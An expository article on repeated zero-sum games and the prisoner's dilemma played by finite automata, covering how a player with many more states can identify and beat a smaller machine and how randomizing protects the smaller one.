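# Repeated games between finite automata of unequal size: when the more complex player gains

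## Repeated games, finite automata and how the size of a strategy is measured

In a repeated game, the same players play a simple game, called the stage game, many times in succession, and each can react to what the other did earlier. Each play of the stage game is a round. A strategy for the repeated game specifies what a player does next after every possible course of past play. The number of strategies grows very fast with the number of rounds. Over a hundred rounds with two actions available to each player, a strategy must specify an action for each of 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 possible sequences of opposing moves, so the number of strategies is 2 raised to that power. Neyman observes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that writing this number in decimal would take more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world.

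The standard theory lets players choose any of these strategies. In the 1980s several game theorists began to ask what changes if each player must use a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. The number of states measures how complicated a strategy the player can use, and two players can have different limits. This makes it possible to ask mathematically whether the player with the larger machine does better, and how much larger the machine has to be.

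### Two stage games

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability p. Player 1 then earns 2p − 1 on average against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. Player 2 can pick whichever reply leaves player 1 with less, so player 1 does best at p = ½, where both averages are zero. The value of the game, meaning what player 1 can guarantee on average by randomizing, is therefore 0. Player 1 cannot guarantee more because player 2 can also toss a fair coin.

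Now take the randomness away. The pure maxmin is what player 1 can guarantee if the opponent sees each move in advance. If player 1 shows heads, player 2 answers with tails; if player 1 shows tails, player 2 answers with heads. Either way player 1 gets −1, so the pure maxmin is −1. The whole difference between 0 and −1 is the cost of being predictable. Neither heads nor tails is a bad move in itself, and all that matters is whether the opponent can tell which one is coming. (In some zero-sum games a single fixed action is already optimal and the two numbers coincide, but Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, notes that the pure maxmin is typically strictly lower.)

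The prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum. Each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D), and the payoffs, with the row player's first, are these:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. An equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player in which neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. When this game is played once, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, although each player would score 3 instead of 1 if both cooperated.

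### What an automaton is

Formally, a player's automaton is a tuple (M, q₁, f, g), where M is a finite set of states and q₁ is the initial state. The action function f assigns a stage-game action to each state, and the transition function g assigns a next state to each pair of a current state and an opponent's action.

In round 1 the automaton is in state q₁ and plays f(q₁). The opponent simultaneously plays some action b₁, and the automaton moves to q₂ = g(q₁, b₁). In round 2 it plays f(q₂), moves to q₃ = g(q₂, b₂), and so on. Computer scientists call this device a Moore machine, as does Rubinstein (1986) in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The transition function does not need the player's own last action as an input, because the current state already determines that action.

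Two famous strategies for the prisoner's dilemma need only two states each. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the opponent's previous move. The permanent-punishment strategy, which Rubinstein and others call "grim", cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever.

| Strategy | State | Action | Next state if opponent plays C | Next state if opponent plays D |
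|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 (initial) | C | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | D | 1 | 2 |
| Permanent punishment | 1 (initial) | C | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | D | 2 | 2 |

The machines differ in a single entry. If the opponent cooperates when the machine is in state 2, tit-for-tat returns to state 1, whereas permanent punishment never leaves state 2.

The difference shows when each machine plays an alternator, a two-state machine that defects and cooperates in turn, starting with defection, regardless of what the other side does. *Repeated Games* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2019), a set of lecture slides from the University of Freiburg, traces the match with tit-for-tat for four rounds. The table adds a fifth round and the match with permanent punishment. The alternator's move and payoff come second in each pair.

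| Round | Tit-for-tat against alternator | Payoffs | Permanent punishment against alternator | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, D | 0, 4 | C, D | 0, 4 |
| 2 | D, C | 4, 0 | D, C | 4, 0 |
| 3 | C, D | 0, 4 | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 4 | D, C | 4, 0 | D, C | 4, 0 |
| 5 | C, D | 0, 4 | D, D | 1, 1 |

The two matches first differ in round 3. The alternator's cooperation in round 2 returns tit-for-tat to its initial state but has no effect on the machine that punishes permanently. From then on, tit-for-tat and the alternator take turns exploiting each other, and each averages 2. Against permanent punishment, leaving aside round 1, the alternator averages only ½ while its opponent averages 2½.

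### Why play must enter a cycle

Both of these matches settle into a repeating pattern, as does every match between finite automata. If one automaton has n states and the other has m, there are only nm possible pairs of states, so some pair must recur within the first nm + 1 rounds. Both machines are deterministic, so the same play follows each time that pair occurs, and the match repeats forever. The cycle is at most nm rounds long.

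Rubinstein calls the rounds before the cycle the introductory part. In the match between permanent punishment and the alternator, this is only round 1, when permanent punishment is still cooperating. The pair of states in that round never recurs. The cycle begins with the pair in round 2, which returns in round 4.

The bound of nm is exact in small cases. Wolfram (2026), in *Games between Programs*, ran all the small machines with two actions against each other. The longest cycles were 4 rounds between two-state machines and 9 between three-state machines, and 792 pairs of three-state machines reached 9. The longest stretches before a cycle began were 3 and 8 rounds, the most that the argument permits, since the cycle needs at least one pair of states. In matching pennies, two-state machines produce a cycle of 4 if player 1 opens with heads and then copies player 2's last move, while player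 2 opens with heads and then does the opposite of player 1's last move. Play runs heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-tails, tails-heads and then repeats, with a match in every other round and an average payoff of 0.

Two interacting machines can thus produce longer patterns than either could alone. An automaton with m states and no input repeats itself after at most m rounds. Gossner, Hernández and Peretz (2016), in *The complexity of interacting automata*, prove that pairs of m-state automata can generate a large share of all sequences with periods up to about m log m. Particular pairs may reach periods of m², but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the period, and beyond the order of m log m there are too few pairs of machines to generate a large share of them.

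Ben-Porath and Rubinstein both define a player's payoff in the infinitely repeated game as the long-run average, which is the limit of the average payoff over the first T rounds as T grows. When both players use finite automata, this limit always exists and equals the average payoff over one cycle, because the introductory part counts for less and less. No finite stretch of play affects this average. A machine that loses its first million rounds of matching pennies and wins every round after that has a long-run average of exactly 1. Economists often discount later rounds instead, and under discounting those million losses could outweigh all the later wins.

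Equilibrium can now be defined for the repeated game in the same way as for the single game. If both players use permanent punishment in the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperate in every round and average 3. A player who deviates gets 4 once and then, facing defection forever, can average at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching to a machine of any size, so the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has a cooperative equilibrium, which the single game lacks.

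### Size as a count of continuation strategies

Many different automata produce the same behaviour, because it is always possible to add a state that play never reaches or to split one state into two identical copies. With two actions and a fixed initial state, there are 64 two-state machines and 5,832 three-state machines, but Wolfram counts only 22 and 956 of them as distinct. (The two-state count is 26 if machines that differ only in their opening move count separately.) The size of a strategy therefore means the number of states in the smallest automaton that carries it out.

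The size of a strategy can be found without searching through all possible machines. After any sequence of moves by the opponent, what remains of a strategy is itself a strategy for the rest of the game, called a continuation strategy. Neyman observed that the size of a strategy equals the number of different continuation strategies it contains, as did Kalai and Stanford (1988) in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*.

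In any automaton that carries out the strategy, the current state determines everything the automaton will do from then on, so two histories that lead to the same state must have the same continuation. The automaton therefore needs at least as many states as there are different continuations. An automaton with exactly one state for each continuation can also be built. Its initial state is the whole strategy, its action at each state is the first move of that continuation, and each opposing move leads to the continuation that remains after it. This automaton carries out the strategy with the fewest possible states.

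Tit-for-tat has two continuations, one for each move the opponent may have made last. In an example from Rubinstein, the player cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects for three rounds and returns to cooperation. This strategy has four continuations, one for cooperation and one each for having three, two or one rounds of punishment left. In an example from Ben-Porath's appendix, the player starts by cooperating. If the opponent defects in round 1, the player defects for ever. If the opponent's first defection comes later, the player defects only until the opponent cooperates again, and then plays as though the game had just begun. Ben-Porath gives the size of this strategy as three, but it has four continuations: the opening position, the position after a cooperative first round, permanent punishment and temporary punishment. The first two differ because a defection is punished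 permanently in one and temporarily in the other.

The number of states measures how much of the past a player has to keep track of. Makarov (2020) writes in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* that finite automata represent exactly the strategies with finite memory. An automaton with 1,024 states can retain ten bits of information about what has happened so far.

The number of states a strategy needs does not always match intuition about how complicated it is. For example, a player might show heads in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and tails in all other rounds. This rule is simple to state and ignores the opponent's moves, but no finite automaton can carry it out, because the gaps between heads keep growing and the rest of the sequence is different after every round. Rubinstein called the number of states a "fairly naive" measure and pointed out that one might also count the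 complexity of the transitions. The advantage of using the number of states is that it is feasible to prove theorems about it.

### Choosing an automaton at random

A deterministic automaton playing matching pennies is predictable in principle, so the theory lets players defend themselves by randomizing their choice of automaton. Before play starts, a player draws one deterministic automaton from those within the size limit, using any probabilities the player likes, and nothing is random after the draw. This is called a mixed choice of automaton. The opponent may know the probabilities but not which automaton was drawn.

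Suppose each player in repeated matching pennies is limited to a one-state machine. The only such machines are "always heads" and "always tails", so each player's best strategy is to choose between them with a coin toss, and the value of the repeated game is 0, the same as for a single round. If player 2 is allowed a second state, it can use a machine that opens with heads and then plays the opposite of player 1's last move. Player 1's coin toss still hides the opening move, but that move reveals which machine player 1 is using. Player 2 therefore wins every round from the second one on, and the value drops to −1, the pure maxmin.

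The results about unequal automata depend on the random draw coming only once. If player 1 could toss a fresh coin in every round, a single state would guarantee an average of 0 against an opponent of any size, and relative size would no longer matter. For this reason Neyman describes the zero-sum theory with machines that randomize during play as trivial. The results therefore apply to players who have to decide in advance how they will play, or who have no reliable source of randomness during play.

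Forbidding randomness would also change the problem. Kalai and Stanford study repeated games with discounting and without random choice of automaton, and find that in a certain robust class of equilibria two players must use strategies of equal complexity. Ben-Porath points out that this does not rule out an advantage for the larger machine in zero-sum games, because those games typically have no equilibrium for the result to apply to when players cannot randomize.

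### Carrying out a strategy and choosing one

In a 1981 survey of repeated games, Robert Aumann proposed modelling limited players with finite automata or with bounded recall, where a player's action can depend only on a fixed number of the most recent rounds. Rubinstein also credits the general idea to earlier unpublished notes by Marschak and McGuire. Neyman and Rubinstein later used automata independently and for different purposes. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman set fixed limits on complexity to explain cooperation in a game of known length. Rubinstein set no limit but gave players a slight preference for fewer states, so that they drop the states they don't need. He and Abreu developed this approach further in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1988). Ben-Porath, whose paper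 grew out of a master's thesis under Neyman, kept the fixed limits but applied them to zero-sum games and let them differ between players.

All of this work limits the complexity of a player's strategy but not the complexity of the process of selecting it, a distinction Ben-Porath insists on. A player with a limit of n states can survey every automaton of that size, compare all possible lotteries over them and pick the best, however much computation this takes. In one interpretation Ben-Porath offers, the player has unlimited abilities but has to act through a limited device, such as a computer. Rubinstein likewise leaves out the difficulty of computing optimal rules.

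The omission is large because, by Makarov's count, there are n²ⁿ⁺¹2ⁿ ways to specify an n-state automaton for a game with two actions, or about 10²⁴ for ten states. Many of these are duplicates, but the rest are still far too many for a player to examine one by one. Choosing well is not always hard. *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* (Gilboa, 1988) shows that a player who knows exactly which automata the opponents are using can find a best reply in polynomial time, as long as the number of players is fixed. But when an opponent chooses an automaton at random, the player does not know which one was drawn. The theorems on unequal automata therefore describe what size is worth to players who make perfect use of it, and a player with a large machine but a poor method for choosing how to set it up may gain much less.

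## How a much larger automaton identifies and beats a smaller one

In matching pennies, player 2 needed only two states to beat a one-state opponent in every round after the first. Much the same attack works against machines of any size. Player 2, the attacker, spends the early rounds finding out how player 1's machine behaves and then wins every later round. But the attacker needs enough states to deal with every machine player 1 might be using, and the number of possible machines grows very fast with n, the number of states player 1 has. In the examples below, player 1 still wins a round when the coins match.

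### A known machine

If the attacker knows player 1's machine completely, including its initial state, n states are enough. Ben-Porath proves this in a short lemma by having the attacker copy the machine. The attacker's automaton has one state for each of player 1's states. In state i it plays the best reply to the action that player 1's machine plays in state i, and then it moves to the same state as player 1's machine. If f₁ and g₁ are player 1's action and transition functions, and h(a) is the attacker's best reply to action a, the attacker's own functions satisfy

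f₂(i) = h(f₁(i)) and g₂(i, f₁(i)) = g₁(i, f₂(i)).

The two machines are in the same state in every round. Against a three-state machine that repeats heads, heads, tails, the copy plays tails, tails, heads and wins every round.

The second equation defines only part of the attacker's transition table. It gives the next state after the action the attacker expects but not after any other action, because this particular opponent never plays one. Ben-Porath calls such a machine a partial automaton. The rest of the attack consists of filling in the missing entries.

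An attacker who can accept occasional losses may need fewer than n states. *On the Complexity of Coordination* studies how large a machine must be to coordinate with a given sequence of n moves. For a large share of sequences, getting every move right seems to take at least n states. Getting nearly every move right takes only m states, where m ln m is a constant times n, and with two actions any constant above about 3.8 works. For long sequences, m is smaller than n. Beating a known machine therefore takes relatively few states, and nearly all of the attacker's extra states go into working out which machine player 1 has.

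### An unknown starting state

Now suppose the attacker knows player 1's action and transition functions but not the initial state. There are n candidates, and n² states suffice.

The attacker begins with a copy set up for the first candidate. As long as player 1 makes the expected moves, the attacker wins every round, even if the candidate is wrong. An unexpected move rules out that candidate, and the attacker switches to a second copy, set up for the second candidate. This copy starts in the state the second candidate would have reached by then, which the attacker can work out before the game because both machines are deterministic. With n candidates and n states in each copy, the attacker needs n² states in total.

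Some machines require far fewer. If player 1's machine shows heads, heads, tails in a cycle and the attacker does not know where in the cycle it starts, three states are enough:

| Attacker's state | Expected move | Attacker shows | Next state after heads | Next state after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (initial) | heads | tails | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | heads | tails | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | tails | heads | never needed | 1 |

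If the cycle starts at its first heads, the attacker wins from the first round. If it starts at the second heads, the attacker wins round 1, loses round 2 to an unexpected tails and wins every round after that. If it starts at tails, the attacker loses only round 1. One copy is enough because this machine always restarts its cycle after tails, so a single unexpected move reveals its state. In other machines, candidates that are now in different states can have produced the same unexpected move, and the bound of n² allows a separate copy for each.

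### When the attacker knows only the number of states

Ben-Porath's Theorem 1 applies the same method to a much longer list of candidates. The attacker knows only that player 1's machine has n states, so every n-state machine is a candidate. The attacker lists them all as M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on.

The attacker starts with a copy for M₁ and works out how M₂ would play against this partial automaton. If play never reaches a blank entry, M₂ already loses, so the attacker adds no states. If M₂ makes a move whose entry is blank, the attacker fills that entry with a transition to a new copy of n states, set up to beat M₂ from the state it will be in at the next round. The attacker then repeats this for M₃ and each remaining machine on the list, testing each against the automaton built so far.

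A machine that never reaches a blank entry must lose. Each filled entry either keeps play within one copy, in which case the attacker has just played the best reply, or leads to a copy added later. Play can therefore switch copies only a limited number of times, and after the last switch the attacker plays the best reply in every round. Machines that already lose still lose when new copies are added, because play against them never reaches the entries that were blank.

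Ben-Porath's own version adds a copy whenever the new machine's sequence of moves differs from all earlier ones, but this can overwrite an existing entry. Suppose M₁ always shows heads, M₂ first shows tails in round 3, and M₃ first shows tails in round 2. Then M₂ and M₃ can both depart from M₁ at the same state of the attacker's machine, and the entry for M₃ would overwrite the one for M₂. A small repair, adding a copy only when the entry is still blank, prevents this without changing the number of states.

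If player 1 has k actions and the attacker has h, an n-state machine for player 1 has an action for each state, which allows kⁿ choices, and a next state for each pair of a state and an opposing action, which allows nʰⁿ choices. It can start in any of its n states, so there are n · nʰⁿ · kⁿ possible machines. The attacker needs at most n states for each, or nʰⁿ⁺² · kⁿ states in all.

In matching pennies this comes to n²ⁿ⁺² · 2ⁿ. For n = 1 the formula gives 2, the number of states that player 2 used against "always heads" and "always tails". For n = 2 it gives 256, although 52 would be enough, since machines with up to two states have only 26 distinct behaviours. For n = 10 the count is about 10²⁵ in matching pennies and about 6 × 10³⁶ in rock-paper-scissors, where each player has three actions.

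These sizes look less extreme when expressed as memory. A machine with 10²⁵ states stores about 83 bits, and a ten-state machine stores a little over 3. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of bits, so an exponential advantage in states can be a fairly ordinary advantage in memory.

The theorem gives the attacker a single deterministic automaton that holds every n-state machine to the pure maxmin or less, so player 1 cannot get more by choosing an n-state machine at random, or even by studying the attacker's machine before choosing. The attacker cannot push the payoff below the pure maxmin, because player 1 can always secure it with a one-state machine that repeats the best fixed action. The value of the repeated game is therefore exactly the pure maxmin, which is −1 in matching pennies. If the pure maxmin of the stage game equals its value, the attacker gains nothing.

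### Finding only the losing cycle

Ben-Porath's attacker prepares for more possibilities than necessary. A machine that loses every round of matching pennies always plays heads against tails or tails against heads. Each of its states lists two next states, but the machine uses only the one for a loss. While it keeps losing, it behaves as if it had no input, so its lead-in and cycle together contain at most n states.

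The attacker needs to know only this losing path. What the machine would do after a win is irrelevant, because under a successful attack it never wins. A ten-state machine has about 10²⁴ possible full descriptions, but its losing path can be described by a sequence of ten moves and a point in the sequence to return to. There are only 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 such descriptions.

The following three-state machine reacts to the attacker's moves, but its losing cycle is again heads, heads, tails:

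| Player 1's state | Shows | Next state if attacker shows heads | Next state if attacker shows tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (initial) | heads | a | b |
| b | heads | a | c |
| c | tails | a | b |

If player 1's machine ignored the attacker, the attacker could watch for a while before replying. Peretz (2013), in *Learning Cycle Length Through Finite Automata*, shows that fewer than 2 · 2ⁿ sequences of heads and tails repeat from the start with a cycle of length at most n, and that the first 2n moves are enough to distinguish them. A machine that reacts can mislead an attacker who only watches. If the attacker shows heads while watching the machine in the table, the machine stays in state a and shows heads every time. The attacker would then play tails to beat heads, but two rounds of tails take the machine to state c, where it shows tails and wins. To learn the cycle in which the machine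 loses, the attacker has to observe the machine while beating it.

Neyman's attacker identifies the smaller automaton by guessing and checking. Its machine consists of many blocks of n states each. For each block, the attacker draws a random sequence of n guesses about player 1's moves and a random return point between 1 and n. It makes all the draws before play starts, so this is an ordinary mixed strategy over automata. Within a block, the machine plays the best reply to each guess in turn. After a correct guess it moves to the next state of the block, or from the nth state to the return point. After a wrong guess it moves to the first state of the next block, or of the first block if it was in the last.

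Suppose the first block guesses heads then tails, the second starts with tails, and the third guesses heads, heads, tails, then returns to its first state. Play against the machine in the table goes as follows.

| Round | Block | Guess | Player 1's state and move | Attacker shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | heads | a, heads | tails | attacker |
| 2 | 1 | tails | b, heads | heads | player 1 |
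| 3 | 2 | tails | a, heads | heads | player 1 |
| 4 | 3 | heads | a, heads | tails | attacker |
| 5 | 3 | heads | b, heads | tails | attacker |
| 6 | 3 | tails | c, tails | heads | attacker |

In round 7 player 1's machine is back in state a and the attacker's machine is back at the start of block 3, so rounds 4 to 6 repeat forever. If the attacker's machine had returned to the second state of the block instead, it would have won round 7, lost round 8 and moved on to a fourth block. The attacker succeeds without ever finding out what player 1's machine does after a win in state c.

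Each block succeeds with probability at least 1/(n · 2ⁿ). Whatever state player 1's machine is in when the block begins, all n guesses are correct with probability 1/2ⁿ. In that case every reply was the best one, so each state determined the next. Counting the state it reaches after the n rounds, the machine has been in n + 1 states, but it has only n, so it must have repeated one and entered its losing cycle. The state it reaches after n rounds is therefore one it already passed through during the block, and the return point is right with probability at least 1/n.

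With K · n · 2ⁿ blocks, the chance that all of them fail is about e⁻ᴷ, which is below 1% for K = 5. The attacker needs K · n² · 2ⁿ states in total. For n = 10 and K = 5, that is 512,000 states, or about 19 bits of memory instead of 83.

The same argument applies to any zero-sum game. The best reply to player 1's move determines what player 1's machine sees next, so a losing machine again follows a fixed path. Neyman's lemma therefore gives K · n² · |A|ⁿ states, where |A| is the number of player 1's actions. This count doesn't depend on the number of actions available to the attacker, which appears in the exponent of Ben-Porath's count. By Neyman's Theorem 3, if the attacker has at least eᴷⁿ states for some fixed K greater than ln |A|, the value of the repeated game tends to the pure maxmin as n grows. In matching pennies, 2.001ⁿ states are enough for large n, because (2.001/2)ⁿ eventually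 outgrows the factor n².

### One fixed machine with about 2ⁿ states

Neyman's attacker is random and has a small chance of failing, while Ben-Porath's is a single machine that never fails. Makarov shows that a single machine can also be relatively small. For every n, a single automaton whose number of states is 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n wins all but finitely many rounds of matching pennies (which the paper calls odds and evens) against every n-state machine.

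Adding blocks to Neyman's random machine is one way to show that such a machine exists. With L blocks, any particular opponent escapes them all with probability less than e^(−L/(n · 2ⁿ)). The number of possible opponents is n²ⁿ⁺¹ · 2ⁿ. Once L reaches n · 2ⁿ times the natural logarithm of that number, the average number of opponents that escape is less than one, so at least one draw of the guesses lets none escape. The attacker can use that draw and no longer needs randomness. For n = 10 this takes about 566,000 blocks, or 5.7 million states. The argument proves that a suitable draw exists but gives no method for finding one, which matters little in a theory that ignores the difficulty of choosing a machine.

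Makarov also shows that the attacker cannot do much better, because every machine that beats all n-state machines in this way has at least about 2ⁿ states. Counting cyclic strings gives a bound of this size. For every string of n moves, player 1 has an n-state machine that repeats it forever, and the attacker must eventually win every round against each of these machines. Suppose the attacker's machine passes through the same state while winning forever against two of them. It plays the same move in both matches, and since it wins both rounds, player 1's move must also be the same in both. The attacker's machine therefore goes to the same next state. The two matches are identical from there on, so player 1's two machines repeat the same string from the same point.

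The attacker therefore needs a separate state for each position in each different cycle. A cycle of length n that does not repeat a shorter one has n positions, and reading it from each position gives a different string. The number of states needed for these cycles is therefore the number of strings of length n that are not repetitions of a shorter string, which is almost all of the 2ⁿ strings. For n = 10, it is 990 of 1,024. Player 1 can also use shorter cycles, and including them raises the total to 1,966.

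The table compares the counts for matching pennies. The random version uses K = 5, so it succeeds with probability above 99%. The lower bound includes the shorter cycles.

| n | Ben-Porath's machine | Neyman's random machine | One fixed machine built from random blocks | Lower bound for one fixed machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 × 10⁹ | 4,000 | 17,000 | 52 |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 512,000 | 5.7 million | 1,966 |
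| 20 | 5 × 10⁶⁰ | 2.1 billion | 57 billion | 2.1 million |

For large n the bounds settle the question, because they differ only by a polynomial factor, which grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. For small machines the gap is wide. At n = 10, the fixed machine is nearly 3,000 times as large as the lower bound, a factor larger than 2ⁿ, which is 1,024.

Makarov conjectured that the approach would extend to arbitrary zero-sum games. In June 2020, seven weeks after posting the paper, Makarov replaced it with a notice that an anonymous reviewer had pointed out earlier, more general proofs of all its main results. Neyman's lemma already covers every zero-sum game, and *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) had placed the general threshold near bⁿ, where b is the smaller of the two players' action counts. Both halves of the argument are short for matching pennies.

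### Early losses and the need for a bound

In matching pennies, the attacker loses exactly one round for each refuted guess, since it wins every round of a block up to the first wrong guess. The fixed machine for n = 10 may still have to go through several hundred thousand wrong guesses before it finds the losing cycle. These losses don't affect the long-run average, but they could make up most of a thousand-round match, and the theorems of Ben-Porath and Makarov give the attacker no guarantee for a match that short.

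The attacker must also know an upper bound on the size of player 1's machine, because no finite automaton beats machines of every size. It doesn't need the exact size, since an attack designed for n states also works against anything smaller. Smith (2016), in *Prediction of Infinite Words with Automata*, gives a short proof that a bound is necessary. Suppose the attacker has m states, and player 1 shows heads m + 1 times, then tails once, and repeats this forever. During the run of heads, the attacker's machine must be in some state twice, so it cycles through the same moves while the heads continue. If it has been winning, those moves are all tails, and it shows tails again when player 1 does, which loses the round. Player 1 therefore wins at least one round in every m + 2. This raises player 1's average only slightly above −1, so an attacker who slightly underestimates the opponent's size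 does not necessarily lose much.

The obstacle is the attacker's limited memory, which some more powerful automata can overcome. Smith shows that a finite automaton with several reading heads, which can reread past moves, eventually predicts every sequence that ends in a cycle, however long the cycle.

A wrong guess does far more harm when it can end the game. In the Big Match, a variant of repeated matching pennies, one player wins a round by matching the other's coin. If that player shows tails, the game ends and the player keeps the payoff of that last round. *Beating a Finite Automaton in the Big Match* (1998) considers this player against a finite automaton. If the player knows the automaton's number of states, n, a fast, deterministic procedure achieves the maximum score. The player first shows heads for 2n rounds. Because this input is constant, the automaton's moves in those rounds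 determine every move it would make if the player continued to show heads. If those later moves include tails, the player waits for it and matches it. If they are all heads, the player keeps showing heads and matches every time.

Without that knowledge, a deterministic player can guarantee only the minimum score. If the player never shows tails against an automaton that always does, the player loses every round. If the player first shows tails against that automaton in round t, the player would lose permanently to a different automaton with t states, which shows tails for t − 1 rounds and then heads.

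## How randomizing protects the smaller automaton, and where the protection ends

The attacks that beat every n-state machine all used a number of states exponential in n. Ben-Porath's Theorem 2 shows that an attacker with far fewer states gains almost nothing if player 1 chooses a machine at random. If the attacker has m states, where m is at least n but subexponential in n, meaning that (log m)/n tends to zero, then the value of the repeated game tends to the value of the stage game as n grows. Attackers with n², n¹⁰⁰ or 2^√n states all meet this condition.

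### A cycle of coin tosses

In matching pennies, player 1 can toss a fair coin n times before play starts and then play the results in order, over and over. An n-state automaton can play this sequence, using one state for each toss. Game theorists call such an automaton oblivious because it ignores the attacker's moves. The attacker may know that player 1 is using this method, but not the results of the tosses.

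Suppose the attacker's machine starts a cycle of n rounds in a state that is independent of the coin tosses. Its guess in each round depends only on that state and the earlier tosses. The next toss is independent of both, so each guess is right with probability ½, whatever came before. The number of right guesses therefore has the same distribution as the number of heads in n fair tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far such a count strays from its average, implies that the share of right guesses exceeds ½ + ε with probability at most e^(−2ε²n).

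This reasoning is incomplete from the second cycle on, because the attacker has then seen the whole sequence and its state at the start of a cycle may depend on it. Ben-Porath therefore considers all m possible starting states. Hoeffding's bound applies to each one separately, so the probability that at least one of them lets the attacker predict more than a share ½ + ε of the sequence is at most m · e^(−2ε²n). If none of them does, the attacker can't exceed that share in any cycle, whatever it has learned, because Player 1 repeats the same sequence forever.

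With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, an attacker starting from a given state predicts more than 55% of the cycle with probability at most e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². If the attacker has a million states, the probability that at least one of them allows this is at most 10⁶ · e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. If none does, player 1 averages at least −0.1.

The attacker's expected accuracy is below 55%. With the best of m starting states, it is at most ½ + √(ln m / 2n), which is 52.6% here, so player 1's expected payoff is at least about −0.053 per round, even though the attacker has a hundred times as many states. Choosing its own automaton at random would not help the attacker, since the bound holds for every automaton it could draw.

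The same formula shows how slowly the protection arrives for small machines. Suppose the attacker always has n⁵ states:

| Player 1's states | Attacker's states | Upper bound on the attacker's expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10¹⁰ | 84% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10²⁰ | 55% |
| 100,000 | 10²⁵ | 52% |

The attacker's lead over player 1 grows with each row, but its accuracy falls towards 50%. At n = 100, however, the theorem guarantees player 1 very little.

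### Other zero-sum games

In other games, player 1 draws each move of the cycle from an optimal mixed action of the stage game, which in rock-paper-scissors means playing each move with probability ⅓. Ben-Porath's proof groups the rounds of a cycle by the attacker's action. The attacker acts without knowing player 1's current draw, so player 1's moves should appear in nearly the same proportions within each group as overall. If the attacker plays paper in 3,000 rounds, player 1 should have played rock, paper and scissors about 1,000 times each in those rounds. An optimal mixed action earns at least the game's value against any fixed action, so player 1 earns nearly the value in every group large enough for the proportions to hold. Smaller groups have little weight in the average.

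Neyman later shortened the proof by working with payoffs directly. Whatever has happened so far in the cycle, player 1's expected payoff in the next round is at least the stage-game value. Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to sums whose terms may depend on earlier ones, then implies that a shortfall of ε over a whole cycle is exponentially unlikely. The proof then finishes as before, by counting starting states. The attacker can also protect itself with a random cycle, so the value of the repeated game cannot exceed the stage-game value either.

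Neyman also noticed that the proof only requires a limit on the number of different continuation strategies the attacker might be following at any one time, not on its total number of states. An attacker with a clock could use a different transition table in every round and still be unable to beat the random cycle, as long as it had at most m possible continuations in each round.

### Where prediction becomes nearly perfect

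The size exponent θ = log₂(m)/n is the number of bits of memory the attacker has for each round of player 1's cycle. If the attacker has a million states and player 1 has 10,000, θ is about 0.002. Theorem 2 covers the case in which θ tends to zero.

Neyman's *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata* (2006) defines the opposite extreme, effective prediction, as playing a best reply in most rounds, with high probability, whatever the payoffs of the stage game. Neyman and Spencer determined exactly when a larger automaton can do this. Let b be the number of actions available to the player with fewer actions. As n grows, the attacker can predict effectively if θ stays at or above log₂ b in the limit. Otherwise, there are some games in which it cannot. The threshold is 1 in matching pennies and about 1.58 in rock-paper-scissors.

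Neyman's earlier theorem required slightly more than 2ⁿ states in matching pennies, which left open whether player 1's payoff changes abruptly at 2ⁿ. Neyman and Spencer show that it doesn't. With 1.999ⁿ states, the attacker still holds the payoff close to −1, though not at −1. The random-block attack from the previous section abandoned a block at the first wrong guess. Neyman and Spencer's attacker abandons a block only when the share of wrong guesses exceeds a small limit. Far more guess sequences then count as successes, so the attacker needs fewer blocks.

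The proof that the threshold cannot be lower in general uses a version of matching pennies with b actions, in which the attacker wins only by naming player 1's action. Player 1 chooses uniformly among the b actions, and an attacker with less than log₂ b bits per round cannot name the right one every round.

Other games may require less. Suppose each player in matching pennies gets a third action that works the same as heads. Then b is 3 and the general threshold rises to 1.58, but any exponent above 1 is enough because the attacker still only has to tell heads from tails. Neyman and Spencer left open how to calculate the requirement for given payoffs.

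### The range in between

When θ is between 0 and the threshold, the attacker can store some but not all of the information in player 1's cycle. For an oblivious player 1 in matching pennies, a counting argument gives the highest accuracy with which the attacker can predict player 1's moves.

Fix one starting state of the attacker's machine. Each sequence that player 1 might have drawn produces a pattern of right and wrong guesses. Two different sequences never produce the same pattern, because the starting state and the pattern so far determine the next guess, and the guess together with its success or failure reveals the toss. The number of sequences that this state predicts with accuracy a or better is therefore the number of patterns with at most (1 − a)n errors. For large n and a above ½, that is about 2 to the power n · H(a), where

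H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

is the entropy of an event with probability a, a measure of its uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has entropy 1, and a certain event has entropy 0.

The attacker has 2 to the power θn starting states. Together they can predict about 2 to the power n(θ + H(a)) sequences with accuracy a, and player 1 draws from 2ⁿ. If θ + H(a) is less than 1, almost all of player 1's sequences escape. The highest accuracy the attacker can reach is therefore the solution of

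1 − H(a) = θ.

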